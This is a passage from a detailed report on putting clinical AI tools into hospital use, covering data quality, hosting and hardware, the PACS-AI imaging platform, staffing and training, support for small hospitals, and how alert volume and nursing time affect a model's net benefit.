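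Correcting these errors by hand can make a live model worse. If a researcher fixes every mistyped temperature in the training data, the model learns from clean records but receives uncorrected ones on the ward. Albu and colleagues therefore recommend only corrections that a program can repeat at the moment of prediction, and sometimes none. *Explainable Admission-Level Predictive Modeling for Prolonged Hospital Stay in Elderly Populations* (2026), which concerns low- and middle-income countries, describes a similar gap. The team trained its model on a database that staff had cleaned at the end of each stay, and expects real-time data to be of lower quality.

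The preparation steps also go out of date. *Machine Learning in Health Care* pointed out in 2019 that a new medicine, a new set of standard orders or a new blood analyser can change the data and cause errors further along. For example, if a laboratory replaces its analyser, potassium results might start to arrive under a different name. The query then finds no potassium, and if the program fills gaps with an average value, every patient appears to have normal potassium. Scores still show up in the chart, so ward staff have no reason to suspect a fault. EHR updates can also introduce bugs, so after each update somebody has to check the model's inputs as well as its accuracy.

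Hospitals with many separate systems have more connections to maintain. In *Artificial Intelligence Platform Architecture for Hospital Systems*, Maimaitiaili, Jiamaliding and colleagues write that the obstacles to using AI across a whole hospital include isolated PACS and laboratory systems and inconsistent use of FHIR by EHR vendors.

### Where the model runs

A model that uses only numbers from the patient record can usually run on an ordinary server. Image and language models generally need graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A hospital can buy GPUs, rent them in the cloud, or leave the computing to a vendor. With a vendor's API (application programming interface), the hospital's software sends a request over the internet to a model that the vendor runs, and receives the answer.

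| Option | What the hospital has to supply | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| On site | GPUs, power, cooling, security and staff | The available memory is too small for a good model, or the hardware ages |
| Rented cloud servers | A secure connection, a contract and staff to run the model | Law or hospital policy keeps patient data inside, or the connection drops |
| Vendor's API | A secure connection and a contract | The same problems, and the vendor may also change or withdraw the model |

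Privacy is the usual argument for hosting on site, but privacy law doesn't always require it. COMPOSER runs on Amazon's servers in the United States, and English hospitals in the LungIMPACT trial sent coded chest X-rays to the cloud, although *The Role of High-Performance GPU Resources in Large Language Model Based Radiology* (2025) says that American and European privacy laws prohibit sending patient images to external clouds. Many hospitals still forbid sending patient data to the cloud or have networks that don't allow it. According to *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026), local hosting reduces the exposure of data, while cloud models may be more capable but need strong contracts and technical safeguards.

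The cost of hosting on site depends mostly on memory. A language model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up about 13.5 gigabytes (GB) even when each parameter is compressed to half a byte. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) puts the total needed to run it at 17 to 25 GB, more than the 4 to 16 GB on a consumer GPU. It also describes running such a model from the ordinary memory of a desktop computer, where 32 to 64 GB is common. Without a suitable GPU, the computer generates text much more slowly, which matters less for a letter that can wait than for a question during a consultation.

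Larger models need specialised equipment. Data-centre GPUs cost tens of thousands of dollars each. An Nvidia H100 draws 700 watts, so eight of them use 5.6 kilowatts before counting the rest of the server, and hospital server rooms often can't remove that much heat.

University Hospital Bonn in Germany bought a server of this kind. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that anyone can download, on eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. In July 2025, 22 radiologists, mostly trainees, used the model for a week through a chat page with ten ready-made prompts. They rated it highly for translating and correcting reports. It did worse at writing a report's conclusion from the findings, and three of the 16 radiologists who tried this noticed at least one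 error that could have harmed a patient.

The system is now an official service for more than 10,000 employees. The pilot shows little about how it performs at that scale, because its busiest hour had only 40 requests, with no more than two at once.

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan runs an even larger model. Its patient records sit on a closed network, so staff can't use outside cloud services for them. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes running Kimi K2.6, a downloadable model with about a trillion parameters, on a single server with eight newer GPUs and 1,128 GB of GPU memory. The model scored 480 out of 500 on Japan's 2026 medical licensing examination. In a test with 16 simultaneous requests, it produced about 57 tokens (short pieces of text) a second for each request.

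The platform has run since 14 September 2026 with a model that passes the medical licensing examination, but it has no connection to the EHR. A doctor who wants a summary of a patient's stay has to export the data from the EHR and attach the file. Enda and colleagues have not yet tested whether the system saves doctors time, but plan to do so after building the connection.

Smaller devices are cheaper, but their results so far are modest. *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* (Dhiman, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at a hospital trust in Hull, England, that runs a speech recogniser and a 27-billion-parameter medical model on one device with 64 GB of memory. The system transcribed simulated meetings about breast cancer patients and suggested treatments from national guidelines. It found about 32% of the treatments the doctors had chosen,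 compared with 14% for a commercial model. The test covered six cases and no real patients, and neither result would be good enough for a clinic.

There is less evidence from poorer countries. Rabiu and colleagues' Nigerian survey points to power cuts and missing equipment, which would also stop a small local machine from working. *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions* (Al-Shahrani, Alharbi and Alqurashi, 2026) also found that staff named infrastructure as a major barrier, but Saudi Arabia is a wealthy country and only 119 people answered, many of them probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Cheap hardware solves part of the problem. A desktop computer can run a model that drafts letters, but a sepsis model also needs digital patient data, which is missing if a hospital records blood pressure on paper.

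### Returning the output, logging and security

A language model can write a fluent note but fail to produce a record that the EHR accepts. FHIR sets strict rules about which fields a record must contain and which codes those fields may use. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) reports that models that do well on medical tests often break such rules. It proposes a program that checks each record, returns the errors to the model, and repeats this until the record passes. The program can detect a missing field, but not a wrong diagnosis entered in the correct format.

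Newer standards let language models request data themselves. The best known, the Model Context Protocol, gives models a uniform way to use outside tools and databases. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes work connecting the protocol to FHIR. This connection helps only hospitals whose EHRs already provide data through FHIR.

A log needs to record the input data, the output, the time and the model version. Without this record, nobody can work out whether a strange score came from the model, a late blood test or a recent software update.

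Logs and chat histories are sensitive data. At Bonn, the data protection officer limited their storage to 30 days. The hospital also had to guard against leaks through the many free software components that a local model depends on. The team blocked the system from reaching the internet, tested the blocks automatically, and set the programs to shut down if an outside connection became possible. No test failed, and monitoring found no breach during the pilot week.

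Few published projects describe this much security work. Maimaitiaili and colleagues rated the maturity of each part of the system from 0 to 5 in 29 studies of hospital AI from 11 countries. Security and compliance scored lowest, averaging 1.69. Infrastructure averaged 2.79 but varied widely between studies. The security score may be low partly because researchers writing a journal article about a diagnostic tool have little reason to describe a firewall.

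### PACS-AI in Canada

Hospitals can avoid rebuilding every connection for each model if the models share a platform. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a platform, which is free to use and runs on a hospital's own computers.

PACS-AI checks the hospital's PACS about once a minute for new studies. It reads each study's DICOM labels, such as the type of scan, and copies suitable studies to a local image server once the scan is complete. The hospital's rules then determine which models run, based on scan type, care pathway and consent. Each model comes in a container, a package that holds the program, the model and the exact versions of the other software it needs. The platform writes the results back to PACS as a report or as outlines on the image, and clinicians see them in an image viewer based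 on OHIF, a widely used free program. Clinicians can mark each result as right or wrong and give a reason. Every model needs a label that states its intended use, known weaknesses and performance before its output can reach clinicians.

Kadoury and colleagues count six hospitals with PACS-AI installed, although one, Polytechnique Montréal, is an engineering school. Only the Montreal Heart Institute and the Ottawa Heart Institute use it on current patients. The other four mainly use it to analyse old images, so there are no usage figures for them.

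In Montreal, three models run on coronary angiograms, X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. CathEF estimates how well the left side of the heart pumps, DeepRV does the same for the right side, and DeepCORO-CLIP looks for narrowed arteries. Doctors normally measure the heart's pumping with ultrasound, which is often unavailable during an angiogram. In a prospective test on 82 heart attack patients, DeepRV returned a result in a median of 5.1 seconds.

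Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the Montreal system processed 413 studies and started 607 jobs, each running one model on one study. Of these, 515 (84.8%) finished and 92 failed. In every failed job, the platform had copied a study that contained no diagnostic coronary angiogram, so it rejected the job before the model ran. A stricter selection rule would have avoided these failures. Every job with suitable images finished, which suggests that the connections were reliable, but the figures cover only one hospital and less than seven weeks, and they don't show whether the results were correct.

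Over six months, the number of procedures in which a clinician looked at a result grew from about 50 to about 110 a month. The later figure would be around two in five studies at the June and July rate of roughly 265 a month.

Clinicians' ratings are the closest available measure of quality in daily use. Over 13 weeks, the Montreal staff gave 638 ratings, of which 498 (78.1%) were positive. The ratings covered only 14.9% of the reports, and clinicians checked suspicious results more often than ordinary ones, so the share of positive ratings is not an estimate of accuracy. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 were for a missed finding that mattered clinically, 33 for a disputed measurement, 24 for unclear text, 19 for the wrong images or the wrong side, 14 for slowness and 9 for other reasons.

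The team also audited every model in its collection and found faults that a list of features would not have shown. The packages for heart ultrasound models wouldn't build properly because parts were missing, including the program that identifies which view of the heart an image shows. Several other models lacked the files that hold their learned parameters, and one label named the wrong type of scan. None of these models had reached clinicians. The team found that different versions of PyTorch, the software that runs many AI models, processed the same images differently and gave inconsistent results. Each container now includes ten test examinations, so a new site can check that it gets the same results as the original site.

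Every site needs its own connection to its PACS and network, and GPUs with at least 48 GB of memory. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) proposes a lower minimum of 16 GB for a hospital AI platform, chosen with smaller hospitals in mind.

Kadoury and colleagues conclude that infrastructure, rather than accuracy, holds models back, but their figures only partly support this. When DeepRV flagged a weak right heart, it was correct 27.7% of the time, and missed findings were the most common complaint in the ratings. The paper reports no patient outcomes, so it can't show whether the platform improved care.

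Some of the team also have financial interests in the field. Robert Avram, who conceived the platform and led its use on patients, holds stock or options in two companies, co-founded a third, and is a co-inventor on a patent application for automated analysis of coronary angiograms. Rob Lewis owns the imaging software company Radical Imaging, and Gordon Harris co-founded two companies. The other authors declare no competing interests.

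### What AI coding agents change

PACS-AI comes with instructions for an AI coding agent, a language model that writes and tests software. The agent uses them to write the two pieces that a new model needs, a file that describes its inputs and outputs and an adapter that connects it to the platform. A person then reviews the result. The agent replaces routine work like the work described in *MHub.ai* (2026), a paper on a similar collection of imaging models. For each model, somebody has to list the software it depends on, download its parameters, describe its inputs and outputs, and set out the steps that turn one DICOM file into another.

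Agents suit such work because the format is fixed and a test can show whether the package runs. Kadoury and colleagues do not report how long the job takes with or without the agent, so the time saved is unknown.

Clinicians can now build small tools in the same way. AuntMinnie's *Imaging fellow tries vibe coding to solve radiology challenges* reports on five local radiology tools that a team built by telling an AI what they wanted. After the first version, the team still had to fix errors, connect the tool to other systems, add safety checks and deliver it to users. HealthTech Magazine's *5 questions about vibe coding security risks healthcare* warns that AI-written software tends to include many outside components, which the hospital then has to track and secure. It also predicts trouble with old HL7 record systems, because the agents were trained mostly on modern code. This trouble will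 probably matter less as agents improve.

AI can also help when a hospital changes its EHR. In *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow at scale*, one academic centre used a language model to find recommended dates for repeat colonoscopies in old notes and move them into the new system. Each date links back to its original note, so a doctor can check it.

An agent with access to the hospital's databases could also find many of the timing errors described earlier, for example by comparing the stated time of each entry with the time it was saved. But somebody has to grant that access, and the agent can't recover information that the EHR never kept. Most systems don't store a full history of changes, and only the nurses on a ward may know that a recorded time of 8:00 means "some time this morning". An agent also can't supply a GPU or the parameter files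 that the PACS-AI audit found missing.

Agents also leave testing on local patients largely unchanged, including silent trials, in which a model runs on live data while clinicians can't see its output. Only CathEF and DeepRV have completed a prospective deployment on PACS-AI. Most of the other models in the collection have only reached integration or tests on stored data. If agents make it easier to add models, the backlog of models awaiting local testing will grow unless hospitals also find more people to do the testing.

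## Staff to install, run and check the tools

Once a tool such as a sepsis alert receives its data and shows its output on the right screen, the main tasks left for staff are to test it, teach colleagues to use it and notice when it goes wrong. Some of this work ends at launch, but most of it lasts as long as the hospital uses the tool.

| Task | Who usually does it | What tends to happen if nobody does |
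|---|---|---|
| Leading the project | A project manager, backed by a senior clinician and an executive | Work stops whenever one department needs an answer from another |
| Connecting systems | IT staff and the vendor's engineers | The tool never goes live, or staff copy data by hand |
| Local validation | Data scientists or analysts, with clinicians who judge sample cases | The hospital doesn't know which patients the tool misses |
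| Training users | Informaticians, educators and experienced users | Staff ignore the tool or trust it too much |
| Monitoring performance | Analysts and a senior clinician | Accuracy falls unnoticed |
| Handling faults | IT help desk, informaticians and the vendor | Staff work around the fault and stop reporting it |
| Updating | The vendor or data scientists, then analysts who retest | The model no longer fits current patients, or a new version behaves differently without warning |
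| Retiring | An owner with authority to switch the tool off | A poor tool keeps running |

The roles largely match the core team that *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) recommends for hospitals with little AI experience: a project manager, IT staff, analysts, a clinician who champions the tool and an executive who finds the money. Outside organisations can supply some of these people.

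Monitoring is easy to leave out, because a tool that is getting worse looks the same on screen and doctors are unlikely to notice when it fails to prompt them. At the University of Pennsylvania, a model estimates cancer patients' risk of death and prompts their doctors to discuss what treatment they want. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that the model's predictions became 7 percentage points worse during the covid-19 pandemic, and that staff discovered this only in a routine check. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the study of the problem, said the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed.

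Hospitals also need someone with the authority to act on a bad result. In a radiology example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), senior radiologists, safety staff and the system's designers oversee a tool together and can suspend it, limit where it runs or demand retraining. At the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, a central team helps decide who will own each model and how to monitor it (*5 lessons from Mayo Clinic's more than 500 AI models*, Becker's Hospital Review).

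Many hospitals have not settled who is responsible for AI. A survey by the consultancy M&I/Partners, reported by the trade outlet Skipr, found that in 30% of Dutch hospitals final responsibility for AI was unclear or nobody held it. In the 2024 survey of US hospitals, 74% of those using predictive AI named more than one person or group as accountable for evaluating it. Yet 18% answered "don't know" when asked whether the hospital checked its models after launch.

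### Dependence on one motivated physician

*Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 55 people, including clinicians, IT staff, managers, lawyers and AI company representatives, at five sites in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland. The interviews took place between November 2023 and April 2024 for CAIDX, a European Union-funded project on AI in diagnosis. One researcher coded the 16 interviews and group discussions from Rostock in Germany, and researchers at the other sites compared the results with notes from their own, so the detailed findings describe Rostock best.

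In the hospitals studied, AI purchases often began with one interested physician, who usually lacked the time, technical knowledge or familiarity with hospital procedure to see the project through. Departments had no staff whose job was to bring in new tools. One radiologist described a constant exchange between the purchasing department, IT, the suppliers and the radiologists, each listing what they still needed, and felt lucky to find anyone in IT who would take on a difficult connection. Junior doctors on temporary contracts took their knowledge with them when they left, and failed attempts made people reluctant to try again.

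The professions also lacked a common language. IT staff and vendors expected regular updates, while clinicians wanted a stable tool that fitted their routine. Hospitals tried to protect doctors' time by leaving them out of early planning, and then received tools that didn't meet everyday needs. One managing director said that when a company invited doctors to discuss a product, the head physician or a researcher tended to come, because they had the time. The director wanted to hear from people who would use the tool daily, such as emergency staff.

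Most physicians interviewed by Goerss and colleagues saw themselves as users and assumed that somebody else had checked the software. One radiologist said of certified tools, "I don't think it's our job to question their validity." The researchers consider this gap dangerous because, in their view, current certification suits AI poorly and hospitals still have to check quality themselves. The interviews predate the EU's AI Act, which defines the duties of vendors, hospitals and users more clearly.

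Some departments had appointed one physician to oversee all IT matters, which made decisions easier but added to a senior doctor's workload. Hospitals in Denmark and Sweden set up central innovation offices that handle the administrative and regulatory work for every AI trial. Goerss and colleagues report good experiences with these offices but give no figures for time saved or tools launched.

The team recruited mostly by word of mouth from its own contacts, so it probably heard from more AI enthusiasts than a random sample would include. It interviewed few nurses or therapists, and five of the published quotations come from a single radiologist. But the sites had already joined an AI project, so hospitals without one may well have even fewer people to rely on.

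### People who know both care and IT

The 11 nurse managers interviewed for *Barriers and Facilitators to AI Implementation in Intensive Care Units in China* between August and October 2025 described a similar gap. They worked in tertiary hospitals, which provide the most specialised care, in seven regions. Their hospitals had IT teams, some within individual departments, but few people who understood both nursing and software. One manager said that explaining a need to someone who knew only IT led to programs full of bugs and repeated rework.

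The same manager also gave an example of what a person with ward experience can fix. Alerts made nurses' handheld devices ring while the nurses were using them to verify information, which delayed the task and could have caused mistakes. The manager had the alerts sent to the nurses' watches instead, solving a problem that a programmer in an office would have had little chance of spotting.

The researchers rated the shortage of such people and the communication problems as weak barriers (−1 each), compared with −2 for cost and for complexity. This may understate the shortage, because a −2 rating required concrete examples from several interviewees, and it is easier to give examples of an expensive purchase than of an employee the hospital never had. Managers may also see less of the daily trouble than bedside nurses do. One manager said that some nurses discuss a system's problems among themselves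 rather than with the head nurse.

### Hours per tool and size of teams

Few hospitals publish how much staff time a tool takes. The most detailed figures come from Stanford and cover a single task, local validation. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes how staff checked two models, one from Epic and one built by Stanford, that identify patients who should discuss their wishes for end-of-life care. The team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one or two years, and compared the answers with the models' output.

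Auditing the two models took 145 person-hours in primary care, 88 on the cancer wards and 111 in general hospital medicine, an average of 115. Processing and analysing the data took 48 hours on average. When the team had to ask colleagues for their opinions, it spent about 24 hours on the requests and another 24 organising chocolates as a thank-you. Collecting and recording the doctors' answers took only about 9 hours. Each audit still took eight to ten months because everyone involved had other work. KFF Health News gives the total for both models as 115 hours, but that is the average per setting, and the three audits together took about 340.

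The team spent about 40 of the 115 hours rewriting code and slides, so it expected a repeat to take 75. AI coding agents could now shorten the analysis further, but they can't give answers in the doctors' place. At 75 hours each, a yearly check of 12 models would take 900 hours, roughly half a full-time post, not counting time spent training users or dealing with faults.

On the cancer wards, the checks showed that Epic's model flagged 28 of the 105 cases that doctors considered high-risk, but only 2 of 22 among Hispanic patients and none of 13 among Hispanic men. Two doctors made all the assessments for those wards, so their judgement may explain some of the difference.

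The size of hospital AI teams varies widely. In an earlier M&I/Partners survey, 42% of Dutch hospitals had an AI team, with an average of 5.7 full-time posts and usually a data engineer, a data scientist and a medical specialist, according to Zorg & ICT's *Hospitals plunge massively into AI*. The Catharina hospital in Eindhoven has seven full-time AI staff, who support 10 to 12 projects and aim to bring three tools a year into clinical use, the Dutch IT magazine Computable reports. Even if they meet that target, this works out at more than two years of one person's work per tool, including the team's other duties. Mayo Clinic's radiology department alone has an AI group of 40, alongside more than 400 radiologists, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo Clinic radiology leads in AI use*.

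Hiring is difficult because technology companies pay far better. About one in four US health systems or large hospitals has a chief AI officer or an equivalent, the trade magazine HealthLeaders reports, but hospitals compete with Amazon, Apple and Google for the engineers who would work under them. Data and technology may be scarcer than staff. D-ITP's *Innovatiemonitor voor de Zorg 2026* (2026) reports that Dutch care organisations score further below businesses on data and technology than on their staff and organisational capacity to use AI.

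### Training

Training reaches more people than any other task. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) recommends a compulsory module for the intended users of each new tool, and "super-users" on the staff who help colleagues with problems and pass their comments to the developers. A half-hour module for 400 nurses would take 200 hours of nursing time, more than any of the Stanford audits took.

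Many care workers have had little preparation to use AI. In a 2026 Dutch survey, 42% of care staff didn't know whether their organisation had rules on AI, and 31% didn't know which tools it allowed, according to Utrechtzorg's *Infographic AI geletterdheid in de zorg* (2026). Nineteen per cent said they were sometimes not critical enough of a language model's answers. Among managers, only 25% felt equipped to introduce AI tools in their team, and 63% had no clear picture of how well their staff understood AI.

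Evidence that training helps is limited. HIT Consultant (2026) reports on a survey of 2,240 US nurses by Incredible Health, a company that helps hospitals recruit nurses. Among nurses whose employers had given them thoughtful AI training, 24% saved more than an hour a day with AI, compared with 16% of those without training. The training may not explain the difference, because employers that train their staff well may also buy better tools. Hospitals that want AI certification from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, must also train their staff.

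Some staff don't take the training they are offered. The chief information officer in the CAIDX study said physicians in particular skipped it, even the sessions that would adapt speech recognition to their own voices. Some of the Chinese nurse managers favoured bonuses, or making AI compulsory for certain tasks. The researchers warned that compulsion could provoke resistance if nurses did not yet trust the tool.

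### Why small hospitals are hit hardest

Most of the work of installing, running and checking AI tools takes about as long in a hospital with 60 beds as in one with 1,000, but the small hospital has fewer staff to do it and far fewer patients to spread the cost over. If its only analyst leaves, monitoring stops, and an independent hospital has no larger system to borrow a replacement from.

Small hospitals also take longer to test a model because they have to wait for enough patients. To estimate the ratio of actual to predicted cases to within about a third, the Stanford team calculated that it needed 176 patients if 20% had the outcome, 66 if 40% did and 19 if 70% did. These numbers match the formula 44 × (1 − *p*) / *p*, where *p* is the share of patients with the outcome. For an outcome that affects 5% of patients, the formula gives about 840.

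A 60-bed hospital that admits 3,000 patients a year would need more than three months to see that many, while one that admits 50,000 would need six days. Checking whether the model works equally well for men and women, or for different ethnic groups, takes many more patients, and the small hospital might not admit enough before the vendor releases a new version.

Large hospitals also find this work hard. KFF Health News quotes Robert Califf, then head of the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as saying that no American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical care. He overstated the problem, given the Stanford audits and San Diego's fortnightly checks of its sepsis model, but both are at well-funded academic centres.

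### Shared support and help from vendors

Gulamali and colleagues propose that experienced organisations, such as academic hospitals, universities, vendors and law firms, act as "hubs" for smaller hospitals and clinics. A coordinating centre would match hospitals with hubs, so a small hospital that wanted a sepsis tool could get help with the contract from one hub and with local validation from another. The hospital would still need its own core team.

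Their main evidence is an American federal programme that funded regional centres from 2010 to help small and rural practices install electronic health records (EHRs). By 2014, 89% of participants had adopted all or part of an EHR, compared with 58% of non-participants. Practices that signed up were probably keener on computers to begin with, so the centres probably don't account for the whole difference. The government was also paying practices to adopt EHRs at the time. An AI model needs checking for as long as it is in use, so help that ends at installation would not be enough.

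Gulamali and colleagues also cite telehealth, another technology that federally funded centres supported. The share of physicians whose practices offered it rose from 25% in 2018 to 74% in 2022. Because of the pandemic and wider insurance coverage, it is impossible to say how much the centres contributed to this rise.

A small direct test has begun. Since 2024 the Health AI Partnership, which several of the paper's authors help to run, has supported four community health centres and one community hospital through monthly meetings and individual advice. Each site chose its own tool, and two chose note-drafting programs. The partnership had no evaluation results when the paper appeared in October 2025. Some of the paper's authors work for law firms or for Epic, and the plan would fund organisations like these to act as hubs.

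The paper's argument about regulation is stronger. Small hospitals would have to give up AI tools if the law required every hospital to validate them locally before anyone had helped small hospitals to do it. Dropping the requirement would leave their patients with untested tools. The case for shared analysts therefore holds whether or not the hub model is the best way to provide them.

Hospitals can also cooperate without a national programme. In the earlier Dutch survey, 14% of the AI tools came from joint work between hospitals, and M&I/Partners took this as a sign that smaller hospitals could now take part. But interviewees in the Dutch study *Exploring the complex nature of implementation of Artificial intelligence in clinical practice* said that such cooperation remains occasional and tied to single projects unless AI is part of the hospital's research strategy.

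Hospitals most commonly rely on the vendor. Skipr reports that Dutch hospitals buy about two-thirds of their AI tools. A vendor can install the software, repair faults and supply updates. CAIDX interviewees also mentioned online marketplaces such as deepc, which let a hospital add products without repeating the technical work. Vendors could also be good at monitoring, since they could pool data from hundreds of small hospitals that each have too few patients to monitor a tool well on their own.

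Few vendors appear to have planned how to check their tools' performance after launch. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had such a plan. Some vendors may monitor without a published plan, but a hospital can't count on it. Results pooled across hospitals could also hide a local failure like the one Stanford found in Epic's model. A small hospital can write monitoring into the contract and ask for its own results, but it still needs somebody who can read them and switch the tool off.

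## Clinical workflow and the time to act on an output

A model may not change care even after a hospital has connected it to its records, tested it on local patients and trained its staff. Its output matters only if it reaches the right person, in software that person already has open, before they make the decision. That person also needs an action they are allowed to take in response, and enough time to take it.

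Hospitals need to consider who should receive an alert. Stanford Health Care uses a model, developed elsewhere, that predicts which patients are about to deteriorate. It alerts the nurse and physician at the same time, prompting them to discuss how to keep the patient out of intensive care (Stanford Medicine, 2024). If only the nurse received the alert, they would have to find a doctor, while a doctor alerted alone might not read it until after a ward round.

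Showing warnings in a program separate from the patient record is usually a mistake, because a busy doctor won't log in and search for the patient again to read a warning that is probably false. Duke's Sepsis Watch, a separate web application, is an exception because monitoring it is part of the rapid response nurses' job.

An output can also come too late. A sepsis warning is of little use to a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics. Slowness accounted for 14 of the 140 complaints that Montreal clinicians logged about the imaging platform PACS-AI. Staff also need permission to act on an output. In earlier work by the LungIMPACT team, radiographers could send a patient for a CT scan the same day. If they had needed to write to the family doctor instead, the scan would have happened much later.

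Clinicians are short of time, so they may prefer an AI tool that saves time to a more accurate one. *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools* (Guhan, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with developers of AI that reads behaviour for signs of mental or neurological illness. One developer said that clinicians mostly talk about accuracy when asked, but will probably adopt a tool that does slightly worse than a human if it saves a lot of time, and probably won't adopt an excellent one that takes more of their time. That is one developer's impression, but it is consistent with a late 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey. In that survey, 59% of respondents named workflow disruption as their top concern, according to AONL's *Workflow disruption biggest barrier to AI adoption, survey finds* (2026), a digest for American nurse leaders. Respondents included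 insurers and technology firms, so the figure doesn't show how often wards have this problem.

### Counting alerts against hours

The staff time needed to check a tool's alerts is easy to calculate, and the result can reverse the choice of settings. In an invented but realistic example, a hospital runs a model once a day on 1,000 inpatients, of whom 20 have the condition it looks for. Sensitivity is the share of those 20 that the model flags, and specificity is the share of the other 980 that it correctly does not flag. Each alert takes a nurse 10 minutes to check, and the hospital can spare 8 hours of nursing time a day.

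| | Low alert threshold | High alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| Alerts a day | 114 | About 30 |
| Alerts that are true | 16 | 10 |
| Time needed | 19 hours | 5 hours |
| Alerts answered in 8 hours | 48 | All |
| Cases reached | About 7 | 10 |

At the low threshold the model finds 16 of the 20 cases, but it also flags 98 patients who don't have the condition. The nurses have time for only 48 of the 114 alerts, so they reach about 7 of the 16 cases. At the high threshold the model finds only 10 cases, but the nurses reach all of them with three hours left over. The nurses would reach more cases at the low threshold only if the hospital could provide about 12 hours of nursing time a day.

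The calculation assumes that nurses answer alerts in no particular order. If they could sort the day's 114 alerts by risk score and start at the top, they would reach about 11 cases in 8 hours, provided the two columns describe one model at two settings. Sorting works for a list that a team reviews each morning, but not for sepsis alerts, because they arrive all day and a nurse can't know at 9 a.m. whether a more urgent one will come at noon.

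Reaching a case does not necessarily improve it. Doctors would have found many of the 20 patients without a model, so the number of cases reached is an upper limit on the tool's contribution. A patient may also trigger more than one alert.

### Net benefit when staff are short

Counting cases reached ignores the harm of needless checks. Net benefit is a measure that includes it, and *Preparing for the bedside*, a paper on predicting postpartum depression, gives the usual formula:

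net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Here *n* is the number of patients and *p* is the threshold probability, the risk above which a clinician would act. If a clinician thinks it worth checking 20 patients to find one case, *p* is 5% and *p* / (1 − *p*) is 1/19, so 19 needless checks cancel out the benefit of finding one case.

In the invented hospital, the low threshold produces 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, which gives 16 − 98/19, or 10.8 cases per 1,000 patients. The high threshold gives 10 − 19.6/19, or 9.0. The result is better for the low threshold, but the formula counts the benefit of all 114 alerts, though nurses answer only 48.

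Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, define realised net benefit as the part of a model's net benefit that a hospital can achieve with its actual resources. In the example, the nurses answer alerts about 6.7 true cases and 41.3 false ones, so the realised net benefit of the low threshold is 6.7 − 41.3/19, or 4.6. The high threshold still gives 9.0, because the nurses answer every alert. To match that, the low threshold would need nearly 16 hours of nursing time a day. This is four hours more than it needs to reach the same number of true cases, because it also causes many more needless checks.

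Singh and colleagues use a model that recommends patients for intensive care. A fixed limit, such as three free beds, reduces the model's realised net benefit. If the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, it recovers some of the loss, though each false positive then reduces the net benefit more. A hospital can do this calculation before the model guides anyone's care, and use the result to decide whether to drop the project or look for other capacity it could convert in a similar way.

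Few developers calculate even ordinary net benefit. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, found that researchers in that field still rarely calculate it, and that most published models there lack evidence that using them would improve decisions.

### Where to set the threshold

A high threshold can waste capacity, even though it looks like the answer to short staffing in the invented example. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) works out the best threshold for an on-request service with limited slots, when some people ask without a prompt and some ignore the prompt.

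In one illustration, 100 people have true needs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model ranks them perfectly. People ask for the service with probability 0.6 if the model flags them and 0.1 if it doesn't. If the model flags the top 40 people, about 30 ask (24 flagged and 6 unflagged), so a service with 40 slots leaves 10 empty. It should flag the top 60 instead, which raises the total need it meets from about 21 to 26.

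With only 10 slots, the service cannot meet 30 requests. If it hands out slots at random, people with little need take places from people with greater need, which Chan and colleagues call cannibalisation. The best policy is then to flag the top 30 people, but this raises the total need met only from 7.0 to 7.1. Flagging nobody would be worse, because about 10 people would still ask and they would be a random sample.

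Under the general rule, the hospital calculates what share of people to flag to maximise the average need among requesters, and what share to flag to get just enough requests to fill the slots. It then flags the larger share. The rule still worked well when Chan and colleagues let staff give some priority to high-scoring patients.

In a simulation calibrated on data from a sepsis warning system at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit of the best threshold, measured as the number of true cases served. With each model at its best threshold, one with an AUROC of 0.806 served up to 22.8% more true cases than one with 0.826. AUROC averages performance over all possible thresholds, but a hospital uses only one or a few, and the model with the lower AUROC may be better at those. Both percentages are the largest differences in the simulation,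 so most hospitals would gain less, but changing a threshold costs almost nothing compared with building a new model.

### Simulating a workflow before using it

Such formulas suit a workflow with one bottleneck, but many workflows have several. Stanford built a model that predicts which inpatients are likely to die within a year, so that staff could offer them a conversation about their wishes for care. According to Stanford HAI's *How Do We Ensure that Healthcare AI is Useful?* (2022), the conversation saves about $8,400 with the right patient and costs about $3,300 with the wrong one. The hospital therefore breaks even if about 28% of flagged patients are the right ones.

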